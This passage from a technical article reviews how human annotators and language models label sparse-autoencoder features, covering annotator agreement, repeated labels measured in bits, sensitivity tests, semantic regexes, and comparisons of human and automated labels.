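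The researchers also rated how well the description of the input fitted the evidence, which is the closest their task came to checking an ordinary label. The published agreement figures don't cover those ratings. The researchers didn't write labels of their own, so the study can't show whether they would have described the features the same way.

### When annotators see the same suggestion

Two annotators who work separately may still not be independent if both see the same suggested labels. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied why language models infer connections between unrelated events. They sorted SAE features into 17 categories, such as "Character Names" and "Temporal Markers", with "Uncategorized" for features that fitted none. GPT-4o suggested categories for each feature, and two experts then chose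 separately after seeing the activating examples and the suggestions. The two experts agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert settled the rest.

This implies a chance agreement of about 25%. If the experts had used all 17 categories equally often, it would have been only 6%, so a few categories must have accounted for a large share of the features. Kappa corrects for that imbalance, but not for the influence of GPT-4o's suggestions. If two experts who would agree on 60% of features unaided both accepted GPT-4o's answer without much thought for 60% of the features, they would agree on all of those and on 60% of the rest, a total of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%.

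That example is made up, and the suggestions may have had little effect in practice. The experts also had written guidelines and a fixed list of categories, which would have helped them agree even without the suggestions. Hiding the suggestions for a random half of the features would have shown how much they affected agreement.

### The second opinion on ICA Lens

The largest check of human labels for language-model features is the second audit of ICA Lens, which measured how strongly a second expert endorsed existing labels. For each of Liu and Han's 127 high-confidence labels, the expert looked at the label and the component's evidence, then tested the label with new contrastive prompts. After seeing the results, the expert scored the support for the label from 0 to 10 and suggested better wording where possible.

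The expert supported 121 of the 127 labels, partly supported the other six and rejected none. The score was at least 8 for 112 of the 127 (88%). The fully supported labels cover 81% of the 150 components in the original random sample.

The table shows some of the suggested changes.

| Model | First label | Score | Second expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Study protocol | 10 | clinical study protocol/approval language |
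| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Because of, As a result of | 9 | causal preposition phrase |
| Gemma 2 2B | Repetition and number increases | 8 | repeated identifier with increasing numeric suffix |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Legal case citation | 7 | legal case citation whitespace |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Is, Was, Has | 5 | is/was after discourse setup |

Some of these changes affect only the wording, but others change which texts the feature is predicted to respond to. "Study protocol" would cover the plan for a physics experiment, which the new label would exclude. "Is, Was, Has" predicts a response to "has" and to almost any "is". The revised label drops "has" and requires a certain kind of earlier text, which is a substantial correction to a label with a high confidence grade.

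The expert also found different patterns behind identical labels. A GPT-2 Small component and a Gemma component were both labeled "If-condition". The expert changed the first label to "then/comma after if-condition" and the second to "If-clause predicate after if this/it/that". The GPT-2 Small component therefore responds after the condition ends, while the Gemma component responds during it.

Liu and Han call the audit independent, but someone who has just read the label "Gaming language" will tend to look for games in the passages. The expert also wrote the prompts, interpreted the results and chose the score, so a generous expert could have been generous at every stage. The lack of rejections is good evidence that few labels were badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that a second person would have come up with the same labels.

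Kappa is uninformative here because the first annotators had given all 127 labels the same grade. If we count "high" and "supported" as the same answer, the expert agreed with them on 121 of the 127 labels, or 95%. But with no variation in the first annotators' grades, the agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is exactly 0. This reflects the fact that the audit included no labels the first annotators considered poor, and doesn't mean that the expert's scores were arbitrary.

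The expert assigned no confidence grades or interpretation types, so nobody knows how often two annotators would choose "medium" for the same label, or "global" for the same component. Agreement on types would be easier to test with kappa than agreement on grades, because the answers are more varied. If two annotators used the types in the same proportions as in the random audit, they would match by chance on about 24% of components, compared with about 72% for the grades.

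### Labels written separately

A limited search found no study comparing free-text labels that experts had written independently for the same language-model features. *C²R* (2026), which studies a new way to train SAEs, had three annotators repeat an automated procedure in which features are explained and the explanations are used to predict when the features will be active. The annotators' answers matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but this is a measure of their agreement with a language model, not with one another.

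The closest example is *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which studied image models. Researchers collected the image regions that most strongly activated each of about 20,000 neurons in seven models, then showed each set to three crowdworkers, who each described what the regions had in common. The workers had passed a short test but weren't experts in interpretability.

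*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) examined a random selection and found that the three descriptions of a neuron "often don't match up well". For one comparison, it kept only neurons with at least two descriptions that were similar enough according to CLIP, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together.

Automatic similarity scores can be misleading, however. When the same study scored several automated labelling methods against the crowdworkers' descriptions, labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than all of them. A vague word is probably slightly similar to almost any description of a picture, while a specific description can be completely wrong. If researchers measured agreement between feature labels this way, two annotators who always wrote vague labels could appear to agree more than two who wrote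 precise ones.

Even people often find it hard to decide whether two labels match. The ICA Lens annotators labelled one Gemma component "Polynomial, Quadratic expression", and the second expert changed this to "minus sign in polynomial/algebra expression". If the two had written these labels independently, one judge might have called them the same because both concern algebra, and another different because only one mentions the minus sign.

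A fairer test would compare the activations that the labels predict. A third person could use each label to mark the tokens in new passages where the component should be active, and researchers could compare the marks. The two algebra labels would select many of the same passages but different tokens within them.

### Finding the odd one out

People can also show that they see a pattern without putting it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave people five short passages and asked them to find the intruder. Four activated the same SAE feature to a similar degree, while the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not that one. The researchers highlighted the tokens that activated the feature in the four passages, and random tokens in the intruder so that it didn't stand out.

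A feature's score is the share of attempts in which the person finds the intruder, and random guessing would score 20%. Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their average score was 65%, rising to 78% for passages with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Two people's scores on a set of 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.77 to 0.93. The two people mostly found the same features easy and the same features hard.

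But each person had only three to five attempts per feature, so the scores are very noisy. Someone who finds the intruder 65% of the time in the long run has about a 44% chance of scoring 50% or less in four attempts. If the two people had seen different passages, luck would often have given them quite different scores, so a correlation of 0.87 would be surprising. They may have seen the same passages, in which case an unusually obvious intruder would have raised both scores.

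Claude Sonnet 3.5 also took the test on these 40 features. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so it agreed with the first about as well as the two people agreed with each other. On the larger set of 56 features, Paulo and Belrose compared human scores with those of five language models:

| Language model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
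| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |

The four stronger models' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, more closely than with the human scores. Each model saw 100 sets of passages per feature and the human only 10 to 20, so the human scores contained more noise, which lowers a correlation. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than the possibility that the models share habits people lack. A method that takes less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the passages are, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

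The intruder test avoids comparing labels, but it can't show that people see the same pattern. Suppose four passages come from contracts and the fifth from a novel. One person might pick the novel because the others are about law, and another because the others all contain "shall". Both would get the same score but write different labels.

### Agreement and correctness

Annotators can agree and all be wrong, especially when they look at the same evidence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of neurons and collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each one. Two annotators then decided whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained strongly activating sentences or ten random ones.

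| Sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on 92% of the neuron sets, but they found patterns just as often for random directions. The patterns also changed with the dataset. One neuron responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs in sentences from Quora (a question-and-answer website), to historical events with dates in sentences from Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of pockets and bags in sentences from novels. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

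Two careful annotators who saw only the Quora sentences could have agreed on the label "questions about the meaning of songs", and it would still have failed on Wikipedia. Adding more annotators wouldn't have helped, because the mistake came from the choice of texts. The ICA Lens audit is less exposed to this problem because the second expert wrote new prompts, but that expert still started from a label based on a single collection of texts.

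Annotators can also agree because they share reading habits. Marks and colleagues' raters often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar. Two people with that habit would agree on "politics" for a feature that responds to plural nouns in political news. Their agreement would raise kappa, which corrects only for chance matches. To expose the mistake, someone would have to test the feature on plural nouns in a recipe, or on a political sentence without plural nouns.

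Annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong. If one had studied the song neuron with sentences from Quora and another with sentences from Wikipedia, they would have written different labels, each accurate for the sentences its author saw. They could have seen from the mismatch that neither label described the neuron's behaviour in general.

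## What a short label leaves out

Even when two annotators correctly agree that a feature responds to plural nouns, their label may not help much in finding that feature. A label is true of a feature if the texts that activate the feature fit the label. To identify the feature, the label must also fit it better than it fits other features.

### One label for 101 features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often experts give different features the same label. It uses the short descriptions that Marks and colleagues published for SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Experts on the research team wrote these descriptions, not the crowdworkers who rated features in the same study.

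The 722 features have only 235 different labels, with an average length of 2.98 words. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) share their label with at least one other feature, and 291 share it with at least nine others. McCann calls this descriptive collision. The table lists some of the most common labels. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3.

| Label | Features | Sites |
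|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

The analysis counts labels as the same only if their wording is identical. It therefore counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three labels, although they mean nearly the same thing and together cover 41 features. The number of descriptions with different meanings is below 235.

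Marks and colleagues labelled features that appeared in their circuits, not a random sample. Several of those circuits match verbs to subjects, so it isn't surprising that many of the features concern plural nouns. A random sample of 722 would probably have more varied labels. But a full dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so there are far more chances for two to share a label. The 82.1% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a typical dictionary. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often, but hasn't measured this.

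### How much a label narrows the search

McCann also calculates, in bits, how far a label narrows down the candidates. A yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates provides one bit. Three such answers identify one feature among eight, because 2³ = 8. Identifying one among 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits.

Suppose you have read a label that *n* features share. You still need log₂ *n* bits to find the right one, which is zero if the label is unique. Averaging this over all *N* features gives the remaining uncertainty:

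remaining bits = Σ (*n*ₐ / *N*) log₂ *n*ₐ

The sum runs over the labels, and *n*ₐ is the number of features with label *a*. Here is a made-up dictionary of eight features:

| Features | Label | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | plural nouns | two in layer 2, two in layer 5 |
| 5, 6 | "she" | both in layer 3 |
| 7 | commas | layer 1 |
| 8 | DNA | layer 4 |

Without labels, identifying one of eight equally likely features takes 3 bits. Four of the features share the label "plural nouns", so telling them apart takes another 2 bits. Two share the label "she" and need 1 more bit, and the last two need none because each has its own label. The average still needed is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels provide the other 1.75.

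Identifying one of the 722 real features takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits (70%), which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty. On average, a reader who knows a feature's label is as uncertain as someone choosing between about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits, about a third.

Labels vary widely around this average. Of the 235 labels, 129 belong to a single feature and leave no uncertainty, while "plural nouns" leaves 101 candidates. The labels supply 80.9% of the bits needed to identify a feature in Pythia but only 61.8% in Gemma, which leaves roughly three candidates per label for Pythia and ten for Gemma. These estimates use the stated counts of 277 and 470 features, which come to 746 after removing one duplicate. McCann doesn't explain why the analysis covers only 722.

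### Adding the location

Anyone who looks up a feature normally knows its layer, so the label doesn't have to identify the feature by itself. In the made-up dictionary, knowing the layer reduces the candidates for "plural nouns" from four to two, and the average uncertainty from 1.25 bits to 0.75. It doesn't help with "she", because both "she" features are in layer 3.

Naming a feature's location would also help considerably in the real data to tell apart features that share a label. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. If the features behind each of the 15 most common labels were spread evenly over their sites, naming the site would remove about 1.4 of the 2.85 bits and leave about three candidates instead of seven. The real spread is probably less even, which would reduce the benefit. Location would also help with some of the rarer labels, but not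 with the ten "she" features, which are all at the same site.

A shared label can also be correct and useful, because features in different layers may do the same job. A model that detects a plural subject in an early layer must keep that information until it chooses the verb, so features for plural nouns should appear in several layers. One of Marks and colleagues' circuits for Pythia has 86 nodes, and their summary diagram groups them by role, such as detecting whether a noun is singular or plural. A different label for every feature would have made this grouping harder. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless, but has no method for telling which. One test would be to change the value of each feature separately and compare the effects on the model's predictions.

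The bigger problem with counting bits is that labels score well for being different from each other, even if they are uninformative. Labels that simply numbered the features from 1 to 722 would supply all 9.50 bits, but nobody would learn anything from them, because every feature already has an index number that identifies it. Readers need a label to tell them how a feature differs from others they might confuse it with.

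The features that a label must distinguish its own feature from depend on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points can share only 30% of their features. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. A label precise enough to separate a feature from its neighbours in one dictionary may therefore be too vague, or needlessly detailed, in another.

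### Testing a label against similar features

The usual automatic test asks a language model to predict from the label which texts activate the feature. McCann points out that this test can't detect collisions, since two features that have the same label and are active on the same texts must get the same score. The proposed alternative, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its closest neighbours:

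1. Find the features most similar to the one being tested. Similarity is the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. One text activates the tested feature but not the neighbour, and the other does the reverse.
3. Give a language model the label and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
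4. Count how often it gives the higher probability to the text that really activates the feature.

Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour to plural nouns in biology. A pair of texts might be "the roots of both equations" and "the cells in both samples". The label "plural nouns" gives no reason to prefer either text, so its score should be about 0.5, the same as guessing. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score much higher. The published formula counts a tie as a failure, so a language model that rated both texts equally would push the score below 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, a feature needs 32 comparisons. McCann describes the procedure but doesn't try it on any features.

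The score would underrate labels for features that have near-duplicates, because the first step picks those duplicates as the closest neighbours. If two features in adjacent layers do the same job, the few texts that activate only one of them will mostly be weak, borderline cases. Labels tend to fit weak activations badly, as Bricken and colleagues found with their Arabic feature. An accurate label could then score close to 0.5 because there is no real difference between the features to describe. If the two features are always active together, there are no pairs to test.

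McCann's simpler correction divides a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. It needs no extra tests, but it is far too crude. A "plural nouns" label with a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009, below a wrong but unique label with a score of 0.2. Annotators could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for one feature and "plural-form nouns" for another. The penalty would also grow as more features were labelled, even if the label and its feature stayed the same.

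### What the notes preserve

Marks and colleagues' labels have an optional notes field, and 70 of the 722 features have a note. For features labelled "plural nouns", the notes include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". Others record that a feature predicts "are" or "were", or that it responds mainly to nouns inside prepositional phrases, a pattern the annotator marked "not sure if spurious".

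These notes record the setting, the position in the sentence, the effect on the output and the annotator's doubts, all of which the shared label leaves out. The second ICA Lens expert put similar detail into the labels themselves. Keeping the detail in a separate field makes the short label easier to search and group.

Of the 70 notes, 39 contain words such as "mostly", "sometimes", "except" or "includes", which McCann counts as hedges. Not all of these express doubt, since "includes" may just introduce an example. But a label with "mostly" beside it predicts something different from the label alone, and a database that keeps only the label loses that difference. About 90% of the features have no note, and a reader can't tell whether the label was complete or the annotator just didn't add one. The notes field would be more useful if annotators had to fill it in.

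### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

A label can fit other features, and it can also describe texts that don't activate its own feature. Activating examples can't show this second problem, because they include only texts on which the feature was active.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a feature activates on text similar to passages that already activate it. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The instructions left out the feature's label, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score. In early trials, including automated labels had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

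They examined an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. These sensitivities are rough estimates because each is based on only ten passages. A feature that would respond to 80% of such passages in the long run has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, but chance can hardly explain the 23 lowest scores.

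The new passages might also have been poor imitations. To check, human annotators compared single passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than the writing.

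One known cause is feature absorption. Kim and colleagues describe this as a case where a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature is active instead. For example, a dictionary may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. SAE training penalises activity, so representing an algebra text with the algebra feature alone incurs a smaller penalty than using both. The mathematics feature then does not activate on algebra. Every passage that activates it is about mathematics, so an annotator would confidently label it "mathematics", but somebody using it to find mathematical texts would miss those about algebra.

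Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. This is probably because larger SAEs have more specialised features, which create more exceptions to the general ones.

Tian and colleagues had to leave out many features, including rare ones and any that often stopped responding when a passage was cut to about ten tokens on either side. These filters removed 79% of the features from the largest SAEs, so we can learn little from the results about features that depend on distant text or on a whole document. Contrastive prompts can expose the same gaps, but only if the annotator thinks to include algebra.

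### Labels that hold for one collection of texts

A label may also hold only for the texts that the annotator inspected, as with the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed from one dataset to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to differences between the datasets. BERT represents sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels so differently that a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in each dataset therefore come from different regions of the model's activity, and sentences within a region tend to be alike. An annotator who sees ten similar sentences may describe a shared trait that has little to do with the neuron.

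A few unusual sentences were also top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest examples for 56 neurons. The most unusual 1% of Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top examples, but the changing patterns persisted when the researchers removed those sentences.

Some patterns did hold across all four datasets. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four, though that is still far more than chance would produce. A label based on one dataset might describe one of these general patterns, but there is no way to tell from that dataset alone.

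The study examined neurons and used one activation per sentence, and SAE features may be more consistent. Drawing examples from varied texts should also make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a large mixture of smaller datasets, and reports that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. This check is easy to run but weak, because two of the datasets could both consist of ordinary prose. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

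Annotators should at least state in the label which texts they inspected. Neuronpedia's examples for GPT-2 Small come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, while those for Gemma 2 2B come from the Pile. If a feature in one model has the same label as a feature in the other, the texts may account for part of their resemblance or of any difference between them.

### A fixed vocabulary for labels

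Short labels lose some information because ordinary English is vague. The label "color" could mean the word "color", its variants or the names of colours. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free wording with a small formal language, loosely modelled on the search patterns programmers use to find text. They developed it by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia.

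| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Members of a category | "red", "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only in a certain setting | "Green" in "Green Party", not in "green apple" |

Annotators can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives or make an element optional. A feature for times such as "6 p.m." is labelled `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Annotators could use the context element to record that a feature responds to plural nouns only in algebra. But the language describes only the text that activates a feature, so it cannot express that the feature predicts "are".

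GPT-4o-mini wrote semantic regexes and English labels for features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and scored both. The results are less favourable to the regexes than Boggust and colleagues' claim that they are as accurate as English labels. The table compares the regexes with the better of two methods for writing English labels. Detection measures how well a label separates texts that activate the feature from random ones, and clarity measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature.

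| Dictionary | Detection, English | Detection, regex | Clarity, English | Clarity, regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 25,000 features | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The regexes beat the better English method's average in only one of 18 comparisons, across six measures and three dictionaries. They did clearly better than the other English method on clarity. Narrow labels tend to lose points on detection but not on clarity, so the regexes may be a little too narrow. The regexes were also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini got only 10 examples when writing them, compared with 20 for the better English labels, and had to write them in a language it had just learned from a short description.

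The regexes were more consistent than the English labels. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of examples, it produced identical regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. Boggust and colleagues want similar features to have identical labels so that researchers can spot duplicates. For instance, two Gemma features in different layers that respond to "Advertisement" got the same regex. McCann's penalty would halve the scores of both labels because they are identical.

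Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the regexes. They asked 24 AI experts from their own institution to read regex or English descriptions of GPT-2 Small features and write three phrases that should activate each feature, plus a near miss that should not. A participant's score was the feature's highest value on the three phrases minus its value on the near miss. Regexes scored at least as well as English for 9 of the 12 features. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 9 times in 12 about 7% of the time, and the researchers had chosen features that both descriptions captured accurately.

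Everyone who saw the regex for the "p.m." feature included "p.m." in their phrases. One person who saw the English label, which mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", wrote about the evening but left out "p.m." For a feature that responds to days of the week, the English label worked better. Many people who saw the regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label mentioned "specific events", and people who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. The regex was accurate, but it left out that the feature responds best to a day named within a full sentence.

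## Human labels compared with automated labels

People and language models can both write feature labels, and their labels can be compared in at least three ways. The first is how well a label predicts which texts activate the feature. The second is how well a person can use the label, since people sometimes do badly with an accurate one, as they did with "days of the week". The third is whether the label correctly describes the feature's role in the model, including its effect on the output. Researchers have mostly measured prediction, because language models can measure it.

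### How a language model writes a label

Most automated labels come from a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and note how strong each activation is. Llama 3.1 70B then reads the passages and writes a short description. In their illustration, the passages include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description is about words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

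A language model given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to write a specific label that fits those passages and misses the rest. If it is given passages from every level of activation, it sometimes writes a label too broad to be informative. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, reported in July 2024 that labels based on the whole range scored better than those based on the strongest activations. Giving the language model the tokens a feature promotes, or having it reason step by step, didn't raise the scores much, because it often focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer labels.

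The 32-token passages are a more serious limit. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts, and they leave those features for future work. Many of the patterns that Liu and Han call long-range or global would be in this group.

### How language models score a label

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A language model is given the label and predicts the feature's activation at every token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

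Simulation penalizes broad labels only lightly. EleutherAI's example is a feature that responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If its label is just "the word *stop*" and the test sentence is "Don't stop the car at the bus stop", the label predicts two equal activations, but the feature is active only once. With each of the eight words counted as a token, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is still 0.65. On a sentence containing only "don't stop", it would be 1.

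Detection is a simpler test in which the language model uses the label to predict which of several whole passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used 70 passages per feature, with five from each tenth of the activation distribution and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI averaged the accuracy on active passages with the accuracy on inactive ones, which would give that scorer 50%.

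Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. The scorer, a language model, receives the label and activating passages with some tokens marked, and classifies each passage as correctly or wrongly marked. EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama-3 70B, did badly at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. A low fuzzing score could therefore come from a bad label or a bad scorer.

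Detection and fuzzing need fewer than 800 tokens of prompt to test a label on five passages, compared with about 24,000 for simulation. The average of their scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so they measure something related to what simulation measures but can rank labels quite differently.

Detection doesn't solve the problem of broad labels either. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so the label "the word *stop*" would score almost perfectly even if it were too broad. EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are a weak test of whether a label is precise enough. A human annotator who suspected that the label was too broad would test the feature on "bus stop".

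### What human annotators add

The table compares the procedure of Liu and Han's annotators with the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues.

| Check | Human annotators | Automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Weak activations | When the strongest examples are unclear | Among the passages for every feature |
| Activations of the opposite sign | When the strongest examples are unclear | None, since SAE features have no negative values |
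| Texts that should not activate the feature | New sentences, matched to ones that should | Existing passages, used only for scoring |
| Removing earlier text | For components that depend on context | No |
| Rewriting the label after a failed test | Until it is stable | No |

The automated pipeline covers weak activations more thoroughly. The annotators' main advantage is the matched control sentence, which can distinguish between two labels that fit the same examples.

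Other automated methods include steps from the human procedure. EleutherAI had a language model write ten sentences from each of 300 labels and found that, for a significant share of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. The group also wrote a crude program to test whether a feature needs context. The program puts an activating token among 19 random ones and checks whether the feature still activates.

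*SAEExplainer* (2026) automates label revision. It trains a language model to write labels directly from a feature's direction. The model proposes six labels for a feature, and another language model writes four texts to fit each one. A label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. The system then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring label to a lower-scoring one, and the whole process runs twice.

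For one Llama feature, the model's first label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten texts written to test this label activated the feature strongly. After one round of training, the label included shipbuilding, naval history and the fates of ships, and eight of ten texts activated the feature strongly. After a second round, it included the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all ten texts did.

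This method is close to what a human annotator does, but it lacks controls. A label scores well if it leads to at least one strongly activating text, so a label that names one reliable trigger can score as well as one that covers everything the feature responds to. The feature may respond specifically to the Royal Navy, or the Royal Navy may be only one of the things that easily activate it. Testing the same sentences with American ships would help distinguish these possibilities.

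*SAEExplainer* uses control sentences for evaluation, and its instructions require them to be completely unrelated to the label. For "Gaming language", a control might be a sentence about baking. Liu and Han's control about a manager who does not delegate was much harder to pass because it kept the structure of the gaming sentence.

### Which labels predict activations better?

EleutherAI made the most direct comparison. One member of the team wrote labels for 35 features from a GPT-2 SAE, language models wrote labels for 350, and Llama-3 70B scored them by detection and fuzzing. The group concluded that the language models' labels were similar to the human ones.

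The evidence for this is limited. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for 35 features has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a modest advantage for either side could easily have gone unnoticed. The labels also came from one person, so they can't show how well human annotators do in general, and EleutherAI points out that people don't necessarily write labels to get high detection and fuzzing scores.

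Different labels can also get similar scores. "The word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" would get nearly the same detection score, even though only one of them is right. The comparison also dates from July 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare human and automated labels indirectly in *C²R*. Three annotators carried out the whole automated procedure themselves. For each of 30 features from Gemma 2 2B, each annotator read 15 activating passages, wrote a label, and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each person made 450 predictions. Language models did the same task, with GPT-5-mini making the predictions.

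The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. Each feature also got a score equal to the share of predictions that were correct. The correlation between the human scores and GPT-5-mini's was only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. A made-up example with five features shows how both results can be true.

| Feature | GPT-5-mini's correct predictions (of 15) | Annotator's correct predictions (of 15) | Predictions that differ |
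|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The two agree on 73 of 75 predictions, or 97.3%, but their scores correlate at only 0.64. All the scores are close to 15, so a single disagreement is large compared with the differences between features. If feature 5 were much harder and both got only 7 right, they would still agree on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation would rise to 0.98.

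The real scores were probably close together too, because GPT-5-mini averaged about 92% for both kinds of SAE in the study. The moderate correlation is therefore compatible with close agreement. On the intruder test, which needs no labels, the correlation between people and the best language model was 0.84.

The high match rate may partly reflect easy passages. Jin and colleagues print one set of 15, for a feature labelled as responding to words for round shapes. Ten of the passages contain no such word, and most of those have nothing to do with shapes. The only difficult passage is about the "eleventh round" of a racing series, which would help to separate "round shapes" from "the word *round*". Two annotators with different labels could agree on almost all the other passages.

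The study shows that people and language models often make the same predictions after reading the same examples. It doesn't report whether people or models were right more often, so it can't show whose labels were better.

### Which labels can people use?

*SAEExplainer* also tested labels on human readers. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they saw a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one with a similar meaning that did not activate it at all. They had to choose the activating text without knowing which method had produced the label.

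An annotator who guessed every time would get about 25 right. The last column of the table corrects for this by estimating how often the annotator could tell the answer from the label, assuming they guessed the rest of the time.

| Source of the label | Average correct (of 50) | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
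| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 24% |

Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the Claude and GPT labels, which also come from Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, wrote Neuronpedia's default labels. Comparing human labels with Neuronpedia labels could therefore give very different results depending on which model wrote the Neuronpedia ones.

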